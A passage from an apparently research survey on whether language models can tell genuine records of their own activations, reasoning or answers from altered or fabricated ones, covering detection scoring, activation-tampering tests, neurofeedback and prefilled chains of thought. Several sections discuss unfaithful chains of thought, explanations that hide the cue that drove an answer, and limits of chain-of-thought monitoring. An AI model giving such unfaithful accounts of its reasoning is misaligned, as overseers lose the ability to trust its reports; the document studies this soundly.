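The hit rate alone is a poor measure of how well a model distinguishes fake records from genuine ones. A model that flagged 85% of the plausible fakes and 60% of the genuine records would catch more fakes than the model in the table, but would have the same $d'$ of 0.78. Its criterion would be −0.64 instead of −0.14 because it flags records more readily.

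Now suppose the auditor pools equal numbers of plausible and inconsistent fakes. The model's hit rate becomes 82.5% and its $d'$ becomes 1.19. This higher $d'$ is weak evidence that the model can recognise its own records, because nearly all of the improvement over 0.78 comes from contradictions that any reader could find. On the plausible fakes, where knowledge of its own states might have helped, the model's $d'$ is 0.78 and the observer's is 0.77, so the model has no visible advantage in judging its own records. The auditor could also raise the pooled $d'$ by adding more inconsistent fakes, reaching 1.53 with four of them for every plausible one.

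Pooling can also create a misleading advantage, not just hide the lack of one. If the observer caught only 85% of the inconsistent fakes, its pooled $d'$ would be 1.03 against the model's 1.19. An auditor who saw only these scores might credit the model with self-knowledge, even though the whole gap comes from the model catching more inconsistent fakes. The model and the observer therefore each need a separate score for each type of fake.

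The samples are also small. With 100 records of each type, the standard error of each $d'$ for the plausible fakes is about 0.18. If the two judges' errors are independent, the gap between their $d'$ values would have to be about 0.5 to stand out clearly from chance. The invented results are therefore compatible with a modest real advantage for either judge.

### Open-Weight Masked Introspection

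*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) applies this scoring to the related question of whether a model can tell that someone has altered its computation. The model isn't shown a record in this test. Its answer "something changed" is scored as "fabricated" would be, and an unaltered run is treated as a genuine record would be.

Ferrara first runs the model normally on a question from a standard benchmark. He then alters one internal component, such as the activation at one layer, an attention head or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The alteration zeroes the component, rescales it, adds noise to it or replaces it. The model has to say whether anything changed and how sure it is. In some runs it also has to say where the change was and what kind of thing changed. Each alteration has three control conditions.

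In the sham condition, the model gets the same item and questions but nothing has been altered, which gives the false-alarm rate. A second condition replaces the targeted alteration with a random one, which Ferrara scales until it shifts the next-token probabilities by the same amount. Earlier experiments matched the size of the added activation instead, but a random direction of equal size usually disturbs the output less, which makes the targeted alteration easier to notice. In the observer condition, an unaltered copy of the model gets the visible text and the questions reworded in the third person.

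The experiments only partly followed this design. Ferrara matched the impact closely for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where the probabilities shifted by an average of 0.231 against a target of 0.234. For Mistral-7B, the random alteration overshot the target by about 40%, and the random alterations for the other six models were matched only by size. The design also called for the best of three observers (a copy of the model, a stronger model and a trained classifier), but the main experiments used only the copy. When the question came before the model had written anything, the copy saw only the prompt.

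None of the eight open models tested, which had 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, distinguished altered from unaltered runs to a useful degree. The most precise estimate comes from 11,216 pairs of runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, where $d'$ was 0.004 and the AUROC was 0.5007 (0.5 is chance). Because a null result can leave room for a moderate effect, Ferrara also calculated an upper bound on the AUROC, which was 0.5015. This bound applies only to those two models. The experiment with all eight models had 508 usable pairs and also found chance performance overall, but with a wider margin of error.

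These two models also show why raw detection rates mislead. In the eight-model experiment, Mistral reported a change in 95% of altered runs and 89% of unaltered ones, while Qwen never reported a change in either kind of run. Someone who counted only hits would have called Mistral an excellent detector. Even its $d'$ of 0.37, measured over 74 pairs, fell to 0.02 over 3,646 pairs. Such a drop is unsurprising given Ferrara's simulation of sampling error, in which the 95% interval for $d'$ is about 1.2 units wide with 32 items and still about 0.5 with 256.

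Unusable answers were another source of error. In a separate set of runs on three models, 14.4% of answers were unusable after an alteration and 11.1% in the sham condition, so excluding them removed a larger share of altered runs than of sham runs. Counting them as "no change" moved the main estimate of $d'$ from +0.004 to −0.122. An auditor testing records should likewise decide how to score refusals and garbled answers before seeing any results.

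A null result means little if the test couldn't have detected the ability, so Ferrara checked for this in two ways. First, he fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report one class of alteration. On alterations not used in training, it flagged all 100 altered runs and none of the 100 sham runs. Perfect rates would make $d'$ infinite, so Ferrara replaces 0 and 1 with $1/(2N)$ and $1 - 1/(2N)$, where $N$ is the number of trials. With 100 trials, this gives $z(0.995) - z(0.005) = 5.15$, the highest possible score. Second, he trained linear probes to detect the alteration from the activations. On held-out runs, they were 95.8% accurate for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral at the altered layer, and made no errors at deeper layers. The deeper layers therefore contained information about the alteration that the models' answers did not convey.

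Qwen always answered "no change", but its stated confidence averaged 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in sham runs, separating the two with an AUROC of 0.647. This was the strongest of eight such results, so it needs repeating. It is still a good reason to ask for a confidence rating with each verdict, since a yes or no alone may hide some sensitivity to the alteration.

Ferrara concludes that oversight methods that rely on a model's own account, including chain-of-thought monitoring, draw on a source that doesn't contain the relevant information. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it asked small models to detect tampering, whereas a chain-of-thought monitor reads a model's reasoning about its task. When Singh and colleagues injected concepts into the larger Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B and allowed only two answers, both models detected a fair share of the injections with very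 few false alarms. Detection may depend on model size or on what the experimenter injects.

### Three explanations for the same answer

If a model beats chance and correctly accepts a J-lens list, its verdict might be grounded in the state the list describes. But the model might also be confabulating, giving whatever answer sounds plausible in the context, or following whatever evidence the prompt presents as authoritative, such as a sentence stating that the list came from a reliable tool. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that accuracy alone can't show which explanation is correct.

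The paper writes the two basic possibilities as

$$R = g(H_I, C, D, \varepsilon) \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = \phi(C, D, \text{name of } I, \eta)$$

Here $R$ is the report, $C$ the context, $D$ the examples in the prompt and $I$ an intervention on the model that the prompt names. $H_I$ denotes the activations under that intervention, and $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are random noise. The report on the left depends on the activations, while the one on the right depends only on the prompt. For any grounded mechanism and one fixed intervention, a second mechanism could draw its reports at random, giving each report as often in each context as the first does, without using the activations. The two would give equally accurate reports, and an experimenter could tell them apart only by changing the activations.

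The accompanying experiment tests how easily the prompt can redirect a report. The researchers steered three open models towards joy, anger, fear or calm by adding the corresponding pattern to their activations, and collected their answers to questions such as "How do you feel right now?". They then asked the unsteered model to predict its answer under steering, for example towards joy. Some prompts included example answers that actually came from anger steering. The researchers scored each prediction by the number of words it shared with the real anger answer minus the number it shared with the real joy answer. A positive score means that the examples had shifted the prediction towards the anger answer.

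| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Four wrong examples, source not stated | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Same kind of examples, true source stated | −0.001 | −0.017 | +0.004 |
| Same kind of examples, false source stated | −0.007 | +0.026 | +0.033 |

Wrong examples moved the predictions of all three models towards the wrong answer. A truthful label removed most of this effect, and a false label left a smaller effect in two of the models. The paper gives more prominence to a version in which the model first had to state where the examples came from, and the results were broadly similar. That version is harder to interpret because the prompt with the correct label also told the model to ignore the content of the examples, so the model may just have followed that instruction.

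The effects are small compared with a real joy-steered answer, which would score between −0.75 and −0.96 on the same scale. The model that made the prediction was never in the steered state, so it had no such state to report. The experiment is therefore good evidence that labels and examples can influence what a model says about itself, but it can't show whether a model would ignore a stored state that contradicted them.

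For verdicts on records, the three explanations make different predictions, and an auditor can test them by changing one thing at a time:

| What the auditor changes | Grounded report | Confabulation | Following the evidence in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internal state, with the text and the record unchanged | Verdict changes | No change | No change |
| How plausible the record looks, with its real source unchanged | Little change | Verdict changes | Little change |
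| What the prompt says about the record's source | Little change | Little change | Verdict changes |

An observer control can show that a verdict required more than the shared text, but if the observer and the model score the same, we can't tell whether the model was confabulating or following the label. Changing the model's internal state is the most informative of these tests. Lindsey placed the word "bread" in Claude's turn where it made no sense, and Claude disowned it. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so neither plausibility nor labels can explain the difference.

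But an injection might make a model more likely to say yes to anything, or the model might notice a disturbance without identifying its content. Singh and colleagues found that models often reported an injected thought when a prompt had only told them to be obsessed with some concept. To rule out these possibilities in a test of records, an auditor could inject "violin" in some runs and "harbour" in others while the model reads the search results, stop the injection before asking the question, and show a list containing one word or the other. A general bias would raise acceptance of both lists equally. If the model accepts the violin list more often after the violin injection and the harbour list more often after the harbour injection, its verdict depends on the content of the earlier state.

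*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) looks inside the model instead, to see whether a report and the behaviour it describes have a common cause. Its models were trained to make decisions according to set preferences, but not to describe those preferences. Some described them faithfully anyway, and in those models the preferences were represented in the same place as the apparent machinery of self-report. This method doesn't require anyone to judge whether the report is true. So far it has worked only for simple preferences in one family of models, and it can tell faithful models from unfaithful ones only as groups, not individually.

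### What a positive result has to beat

Evidence from inside the model needs controls too. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied explanations that models give after answering a multiple-choice question. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. In three of the four models tested, at most 1.8% of explanations attributed the answer to the expert. When an explanation omits the expert, the transcript looks the same whether the model made up the explanation afterwards or drew on the expert's opinion without mentioning it.

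Researchers usually try to settle this by finding components that matter for the explanation, by copying activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage, or by finding a direction in the activations that encodes the expert's choice. Each method can give an impressive result for the wrong reason. A component may matter for writing any fluent text, and copying in almost any foreign activation will change the output somewhat. Eftekharizadeh therefore requires a control that goes through the same procedure but lacks the specific information in question, and counts only the excess:

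$$\text{specificity} = \Delta(I_C) - \Delta(I_0)$$

$\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of an intervention meant to work through the expert's choice $C$, and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of the control. In the most striking case, a direction in the activations recovered the expert's choice almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.95$), and changing it affected the explanation more than changing a random direction of similar geometry. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and fitted a new direction in the same way, the new direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect, which the comparison with a random direction would not have revealed.

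In a test of records, a readout from another input can serve the same purpose as the scrambled direction. It comes from the same tool and has the same style and typical errors, but it doesn't reflect the state the model is supposed to recognise. Invented lists are a weaker control, because a model can reject them for not looking like the tool's output. Even readouts from another input need an observer control, because they may simply fit the text less well.

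Eftekharizadeh also fixed the methods and decision rules before looking at the final results, and used the final test data only once for each method. Otherwise a researcher could keep trying methods until one succeeded by chance. For tests of records, this means choosing the fakes, the wording and the observers on one set of inputs and reporting results from another.

Under the standard, a model that does no better than the observer gets the verdict "not established", because another question, layer or kind of record might have revealed access to its states. A positive result has to beat its control, and even then it may have another explanation. One of Eftekharizadeh's four models passed on one measure, but the real intervention and its control had changed the activations by different amounts. The expert's choice also varied with whether it matched the model's answer, so either difference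 might account for the result.

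## Showing a model readings taken from its own activations

A limited search of papers and the web found no study that gives a model real, invented and contradictory readouts of its own activations and asks it which are real or what they mean. The closest match is an informal project announced on the forum Hacker News in *I built a web tool*. The tool runs a version of the J-lens on small open models. It can show a model its own readout, let the model choose a concept to suppress or amplify, and run the prompt again. The post doesn't mention invented readouts, judgments by the model about whether a readout is real, or the number of trials, so we can't tell from it whether a model that suppresses a concept such as "sea" after reading a genuine readout would treat an invented one differently.

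Researchers have studied numerical readings more systematically. They show a model scores computed from its own activations, then test whether it can predict further scores or change them. Neither task requires the model to judge whether a record is genuine, but prediction comes close, because a model that can predict its score for a sentence can compare that prediction with any score an auditor shows it.

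### Learning to predict the model's own scores

In neuroscience, neurofeedback means measuring a person's brain activity and showing it to them as a single number. In a typical experiment, people look at frightening pictures, see a fear score and try to lower it using any mental strategy that works. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted the method to language models. They wanted to know why models can report some of their intermediate steps but not others. In earlier work they cite, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly described how it had computed a short formula with a square root. When it added 36 and 59, it used several mechanisms at once, including one for sums near 92, but it described steps it had not used.

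The experiment starts with a direction $v$ in the activations at layer $\ell$. The researchers run the model on a sentence, average the activations over its $n$ tokens and measure how far the average points along $v$:

$$s = v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j^{\ell}$$

The researchers do this for many sentences and split the scores into two groups, labelled 0 and 1. They then put some of the labelled sentences into a conversation. All the labels in one conversation come from the same direction, and only the examples indicate which direction it is. Finally, the model has to label a new sentence. The correct label is the one the researchers computed from the model's own activations.

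The sentences came from ETHICS, a dataset of first-person descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour. In one, a parent tells a crying baby "I loved her", and its counterpart replaces "loved" with "hated". The researchers used the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences, as well as several principal components. These are the directions along which the activations vary most, ranked from most variation to least. Most of them overlapped little with the moral direction, so they had no obvious meaning.

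Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate as the number of examples grew. Its accuracy rose fastest for the moral direction and soon levelled off. Accuracy was lower but still substantial for the principal components, and higher for the early components than the later ones. For all directions, the model did significantly worse than an ideal observer, which sets a theoretical upper bound on accuracy given the activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a small part of their activations, which they call a "metacognitive space". They don't claim that the method reveals abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. They see its advantage as having labels that specify exactly which internal quantity a report should match.

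All the labels in this experiment are genuine records, but the model has to produce a label instead of judging whether one is genuine. The researchers also computed the labels from an earlier run, and the model's activations for the same sentence will be somewhat different when the sentence follows a long list of examples.

### Labels that follow the text

The label may be easy to guess from the sentence, even though the direction is internal to the model. Singh and colleagues tested this for the principal components by training classifiers on the model's layer-0 representations, where each token has a fixed list of numbers that no layer has yet combined with those of its neighbours. They averaged these lists over the sentence, which preserved information about which words were present but almost none about how they fitted together. With 100 to 400 training sentences, the classifiers matched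 or exceeded the accuracy of models given the same number of examples. A principal component with no obvious meaning can still track something visible in the text, such as sentence length.

Under the shuffled-label control described in the previous section, accuracy for the moral direction fell nearly to chance for Llama-3.1-8B, and Llama-3.1-70B gave similar results.

This control matters when testing whether a model can distinguish real labels from arbitrary ones. Suppose an auditor shows the model 20 sentences with genuine labels from the moral direction and, in another conversation, the same sentences with labels chosen by coin flips. The genuine labels mostly put kind actions in one group and cruel ones in the other, so any reader can identify them from the sentences alone. If the genuine labels instead come from a direction fitted to shuffled labels, both sets look random to a reader,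 and only a model with some information about its activations could identify the genuine set.

A model that can predict its genuine labels could tell them from coin flips by counting how many of the labels it sees match its predictions. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy at predicting genuine labels, with both labels equally common, and let $K$ be the number of labels it sees. Its predictions will match about $aK$ genuine labels but only about $K/2$ coin flips. If $a$ is 0.8 and $K$ is 20, the averages are 16 and 10, about three standard deviations apart, so the model could give reliable verdicts. If $a$ is 0.5, both averages are 10 and this method fails. The results of Singh and colleagues therefore suggest that the models could recognise genuine labels that follow the meaning of the text, as an outside observer could, but would do little better than guess when the labels don't follow it.

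One objection to the control is that a few hundred examples can't single out an arbitrary direction in the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama-3.1-8B activation, even for a learner that sees every number. After a reviewer raised this problem, the researchers repeated the test on a Qwen model that can take in enough examples. Accuracy was again high for the real moral labels and low for the control. A model might still have the information but be unable to learn an arbitrary rule from examples. A good comparison would be a classifier that sees the activations and gets the same examples. If it also failed, the model's failure would be weak evidence about access. Singh and colleagues claim only that the published results don't require privileged access, and they leave open whether some version of the task could.

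### Predicting the strength of competing beliefs

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tried to find a score that can't be inferred from the text. They gave models a question and a false claim, such as that, according to an encyclopedia, Fiat made the Infiniti QX. Each model then had two candidate answers, Nissan from its own knowledge and Fiat from the prompt, and it reasoned in writing before choosing one.

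To measure how strongly each candidate was present during this reasoning, the researchers used Patchscopes, the untrained verbalising method mentioned earlier. They took an activation $h_i^{\ell}$ from step $i$ of the reasoning and inserted it in place of "x" in the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They then let the model continue and checked whether the candidate's name appeared. The score $\psi$ for an activation is 1 if the name appears in any of several such attempts and 0 if it doesn't. The belief dominance of a candidate $b$ is the average over the $|g|$ steps of the reasoning and the $L$ layers:

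$$\mathrm{BD}(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_i \sum_\ell \psi(h_i^{\ell}, b)$$

In practice, they averaged over a range of middle and upper layers.

They sorted the results into low, middle and high groups, labelled 1 to 3. The model saw 30 questions with their labels, ten from each group, and had to label at least 810 others. In the prompt, they called the label a "brain activation" score but didn't explain what it measured. On factual questions, Gemma-3-27B gave the right label 42 to 48% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 46 to 54%. On a harder task about what a pronoun refers to, Gemma scored 39 to 43% and Llama 34 to 35%. Guessing at random would give 33%, and all the results except Llama's on pronouns were significantly better. But the sorting method doesn't produce groups of equal size, so a model that always gave the most common label might also beat 33%.

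The researchers then kept the text the same but inserted an activation that encoded the false candidate while the model read the question. On factual questions, Gemma then predicted a high score for the false candidate in 47% of cases, up from 17%, and a low score in 20%, down from 54%. It also predicted a low score for the true candidate more often, in 58% of cases instead of 48%. The pattern was less consistent for pronouns. Llama's predictions also shifted on factual questions but not on pronouns, where it nearly always predicted a low score.

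These shifts are better evidence than the accuracy figures, because a prediction based only on the visible words would not have moved. They establish that the model's answer depends on its internal state. Whether the answer depends on the strength of a belief is less clear, and Singh and colleagues give a reason for doubt. They trained classifiers on the layer-0 representations of just two names from each question and withheld everything else, including the fact that the prompt contained a false claim. The classifiers did at least as well as the models:

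| Basis of the prediction (factual questions) | Llama, true candidate | Llama, false candidate | Gemma, true candidate | Gemma, false candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, from 30 examples | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier, subject and false candidate | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Classifier, true and false candidates | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

They think the likely explanation is something as simple as how common each name is, since models recall common facts more easily. The model might therefore estimate the score from the names, and inserting an activation that encodes "Fiat" would disturb that estimate even if the model were not monitoring any belief. But the classifiers learned from half of the 900 questions, while the models saw only 30 examples. The comparison therefore shows that the names carry enough information, but not that an outside reader could learn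 the rule as quickly as the model did.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by measuring belief dominance again after each insertion. If the model monitors the belief, its prediction should follow the new measurement, even when different insertions of the same name change belief dominance by different amounts.

The score also doesn't match the task, because it describes reasoning the model wrote in an earlier run, and in the labelling task the model doesn't answer the question. The activations behind the score are gone, so a correct label has to come from the text or from self-simulation.

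### Trying to change the scores

Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to move their activations along the chosen direction. When the model wrote its own sentence, the scores moved as requested. They still moved when the researchers supplied the sentence, though much less. Aoki and colleagues object that the first result needs no access to activations, because a model that has seen kind sentences labelled 1 can write another kind sentence. Supplying the sentence doesn't fully solve this problem, since the examples still reveal what the label means. The model may be preparing to write something kind when the supplied words replace its own, and its activations may reflect that plan.

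Their own design leaves out the examples. The prompt introduces a "score maximization game" and tells the model to repeat the same sentence every turn. After each repetition, the model receives a score from 0 to 100, with no explanation of how it is calculated. In some sessions, the score is a probe's estimate, in percent, of the probability that the sentence has a certain property, such as being positive. In others it is 100 minus that number, and in a third set it is random. If models can control the property, the probe's estimate should end up higher in the first set of sessions than in the second.

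Four models played 50 turns with each sentence, using about 250 sentences from each of three datasets, and the researchers read activations at five depths. After each turn, they also asked the model, outside the main conversation, whether the sentence was positive or negative, or the equivalent question for the other datasets. Of the 120 comparisons, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction, including 24 of 40 on the sentiment dataset but only 8 of 40 on true and false statements. Every effect was small. At the middle layer on the sentiment dataset, the probe's output rose over the session in all three conditions, including the one with random scores. Without that condition, researchers could have mistaken the rise for control. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models can't reliably control states they would need privileged access to, but don't take failure on this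 task as proof that the ability is absent.

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, separated skill at the game from access to activations. One model, the writer, composed the sentences, and the score came from the activations of the subject model as it read them. The researchers paired each of five models with itself and with the other four, using 42 scores, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text. Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points within 20 turns, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. Both moved the scores of other models by similar amounts. The researchers used the mixed pairs to estimate how skilled each writer was and how easily each subject's scores moved. They then used these estimates to predict how well each model would do on itself. No model did significantly better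 on itself than predicted.

The designers chose scores with no obvious link to the words, yet a different model could learn within 20 turns which sentences raised them. Anyone who tries to build a record that outsiders can't judge could run into the same problem.

In a second experiment, the sentence was fixed and the researchers placed it directly in the model's turn, so the model generated nothing. For each instruction $o$, to raise or to lower the score, they took the average difference between sessions with real scores and sessions with random ones, and then subtracted one instruction from the other:

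$$\tau^{o} = \text{mean}\big(y^{o}_{\text{real}} - y^{o}_{\text{random}}\big), \qquad D = \tau^{\max} - \tau^{\min}$$

Here $y$ is the score computed from the activations, regardless of the number the model saw. Drift that is the same under both instructions cancels out, so a positive $D$ means that real scores helped the model move in the right direction. After 30 turns, Qwen3.5-27B had the largest $D$, at 1.8 points. Qwen3.6-27B followed with 1.1, and Gemma-4-31B reached only 0.4. On this scale, 98% of ordinary sentences fall within a range of 100 points. The other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero, including Qwen3-32B, which had also produced few significant results for Aoki and colleagues.

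The two papers are compatible if control is rare and weak and appears mainly in some newer models. For those three models, real scores had an effect that random scores lacked, even though the text of the sentence never changed. Baldelli and colleagues don't know how the effect arises and don't call it introspection. They also can't rule out that random scores act differently under the two instructions, which would distort $D$. The effect is under two points, which is too small to suggest that the models could have recognised their own scores if asked.

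### What nobody has asked the models

Some of these experiments used invented scores, but none of them asked the model whether the scores were real.

| Experiment | What the model sees | What it has to do | Invented scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji-An and colleagues, prediction | Sentences with labels from its activations | Label a new sentence | None |
| Singh and colleagues, shuffled control | Sentences with labels from an arbitrary direction in its activations | Label a new sentence | None |
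| Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues | Questions with belief scores from earlier runs | Label a new question | None |
| Aoki and colleagues | A score after each repetition of a sentence | Raise the score | Random numbers in one condition |
| Baldelli and colleagues | A score after each sentence | Raise or lower the score | Random numbers in the control sessions |

The last two designs could become a direct test if the experimenter asked the model at the end of each session whether the scores came from its own activations. Random numbers would be poor fakes because they jump around, while real scores for successive turns resemble each other. An observer could often tell them apart without knowing anything about the model. Studies of human neurofeedback use a better control, in which one person sees feedback recorded from another. Baldelli and colleagues considered replaying the scores of a different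 sentence but decided against it because the choice of sentence would be arbitrary. An experimenter who asked the model whether the scores were its own could replay scores from many sentences and average the model's verdicts.

The model would also need to know the scale to interpret a score of 52, so the prompt would have to begin with genuine scores that are truthfully labeled as real. As in the prediction task, the scores should come from a direction that a classifier can learn from the activations on these examples but not from their words. Otherwise the result would be uninformative, because the model could fail for lack of adequate examples or succeed using only the words.

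Two different scores for the same sentence can both be genuine, because the activations depend on everything that comes before the sentence. A score of 130 is impossible in the design of Aoki and colleagues, which only allows 0 to 100, but it could be genuine in that of Baldelli and colleagues, which has no cap. A model can't fairly be marked wrong for accepting an impossible score unless the prompt included the scoring rules.

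No experimenter asked the model to explain what a score meant, either. Aoki and colleagues asked whether the sentence was positive, which the model could answer by reading the sentence. Baldelli and colleagues told the model how the score worked in half of their sessions, but only to see whether this improved its control, and it made no difference for the two Qwen models. An experimenter could instead show the model genuine scores without explanation and ask what they measure. The answer would be easy to check because the experimenter chose the direction, but an observer given the same sentences and scores would also have to attempt the question for comparison.

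## Altering a model's written reasoning and earlier answers

A chain of thought or an earlier answer is easier to falsify in a controlled way than a score or a readout, because the tester knows exactly which words the model wrote and no measuring instrument can add errors. The tester copies the text, changes part of it and places the result in the model's turn as if the model had written it, a technique called prefilling.

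But these records are weaker evidence about internal activity, because the reasoning a model writes may not describe how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found misleading chains of thought even on realistic prompts with no planted bias. *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter* (2026) distinguishes whether a trace looks suspicious from whether the answer depends on it, and reports that this dependence varies with the task and the layer. A model may therefore recognise reasoning as its own writing without knowing anything about the computation behind the answer.

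### How improbable the inserted words were

When a tester prefills an edited text, the server computes new activations for it. The model can't compare these with the activations from the original run, because those are not in the conversation. But the activations just before an inserted word still contain the model's prediction of the next word, and the inserted word may be one the model would almost never have chosen. If the model could notice this mismatch, it would have a cue from its own stored states.

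Two standard quantities make the cue precise. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, measures how unlikely a token $x_t$ was by its surprisal $s_t$, and how uncertain the prediction was by its entropy $H_t$:

$$s_t = -\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_t = -\sum_x p(x \mid x_{<t})\,\ln p(x \mid x_{<t})$$

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.7, and a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a surprisal of 9.2. If a model draws its tokens from its own probabilities, surprisal and entropy are equal on average over a long text. So a passage whose surprisal stays well above the entropy probably came from another source. Low surprisal doesn't show that the model wrote a passage, since bland text by another author can have a lower surprisal than the model's own writing.

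It is unclear whether a model can use this cue. Computation at later tokens can't access the top layer, so the model would have to rely on an earlier version of the prediction in the layers below. The cue also isn't exclusive to the model, since anyone with the weights can calculate the surprisal, and a different model with similar training will assign low probability to roughly the same words.

Cetoli had nineteen open models, with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters, answer 100 factual questions. Each time a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf" before the model continued. For every model, average surprisal over the next eight tokens was 0.06 to 0.54 higher than in its undisturbed answers. A jury of three language models then read the replies. Depending on the model, between 1% and 46% of replies included a remark that a word was out of place, but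 fewer than 0.1% of all replies mentioned a substitution. The model with the largest rise in surprisal, gpt-oss-20B, remarked on the odd word in only 13% of its replies.

The rise in surprisal doesn't prove that the models registered the words as foreign. Cetoli left the inserted word's own surprisal out of the average, and any model that reads a garbled sentence will be less certain how it continues. The program also kept replacing "the" in the models' comments, which made it hard for them to describe the change. For example, one reply stated that "Lantern is replaced with lantern". Some replies presented the odd word as the model's own joke.

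### Edits to chains of thought

Napa and colleagues asked models directly whether someone had changed their reasoning. They tested four open models: GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The models answered 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond), 200 questions on a wider range of subjects (MMLU-Pro) and the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. The prompt warned that someone had access to the model's chain of thought and might have modified it. Without this warning, the models detected changes no better than chance, so the researchers dropped that version.

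In the completed condition, the model received a whole trace and only had to say whether it had been modified. In the partial condition, it received the first half of a trace, continued the reasoning, solved the problem and then said whether the half it received had been modified. The researchers altered a random half of the traces in both conditions. In a separate test, they altered every trace, told the model what kind of change to look for and asked it to locate the change.

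| Edit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insert one irrelevant sentence | Completed, partial, location | Detected best; located in 42.5% to 89.5% of MMLU-Pro traces |
| Delete the last half | Completed | Mostly no better than chance on GPQA and MMLU-Pro |
| Replace with another model's reasoning | Completed, partial | At best modestly above chance, sometimes below it |
| Paraphrase the first half | Partial | Mostly near chance, sometimes below it |
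| Delete one step | Location | Low single-digit percentages on MMLU-Pro |
| Paraphrase one step | Location | Low single-digit percentages on MMLU-Pro |

The irrelevant sentence was always the same one, about the Amazon rainforest. When the researchers replaced it with a sentence that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the previous step, accuracy in the partial condition fell below chance. The models had apparently detected the original sentence by its change of topic, which any reader would notice. Some of their subtler successes also needed only careful reading. Kimi, for example, found a deleted step because the trace covered answer options A to G and then skipped to I.

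The results for half-deleted traces count against the improbability cue. These traces stop where the model would normally have kept reasoning, so the stop should be very improbable, yet most models failed to report it reliably. However, a single improbable token may be easy to miss.

Napa and colleagues report accuracy but no separate hit and false-alarm rates. With half the traces altered, accuracy is

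$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(H + 1 - F)$$

where $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate. An accuracy of 60% could come from a model that caught 20% of the edits and never raised a false alarm. It could equally come from a model that caught 95% of the edits but also rejected 75% of the genuine traces. An overseer could act on the first model's accusations but would learn very little from the second's. The samples also leave room for error. Near 50%, the margin is about 7 points either way with 200 problems and about 18 points with the 30 AIME problems.

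To test whether the models were using self-knowledge, the researchers repeated the completed condition with traces written by other models. On MMLU-Pro, no model was significantly better at detecting edits to its own reasoning than to other models' reasoning, and GPT-OSS and Kimi scored slightly higher on other models' reasoning. In some tests, DeepSeek was much better at finding the irrelevant sentence in other models' traces than in its own. Napa and colleagues conclude that detection reflects a general ability to notice abnormal reasoning.

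That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison changes which model wrote the trace while keeping the same judge, so it isn't an observer control. If GPT-OSS writes unusually messy traces, edits to them may be hard for any judge to find, which could hide an advantage GPT-OSS has on its own traces. Pairing every judge with every author, as Baldelli and colleagues did for neurofeedback, would separate the effect of messy traces from that advantage.

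### Answers against the model's preferences

Napa and colleagues couldn't test leading closed models because their interfaces don't accept prefilled reasoning. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, worked around this by placing the reasoning inside a thinking tag in the visible reply.

The researchers wanted text that a model clearly wouldn't have written. They avoided harmful content because a model might reject it whatever its source. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 harmless either-or questions, such as whether to choose indie or blockbuster games, and the researchers kept 1,527 after removing duplicates. Each model answered seven rewordings of each question, and a preference counted as stable only if the model chose the same option all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 stable preferences, and eight models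 had enough for the experiment.

The researchers then had each model write a text in favour of the option it didn't prefer, and inserted that text into a new conversation. After the model had continued, they explained that someone might have inserted text and asked whether all of its earlier content was its own. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 were:

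| Inserted text | Model says "not me" | Returns to its usual preference but says "me" | Says "not me" but follows the inserted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 34% | 25% | 11% |
| First 25 or so words of the answer | 35% | 12% | 28% |
| A complete earlier answer, after which the user asks for a final choice | 9% | 28% | 4% |

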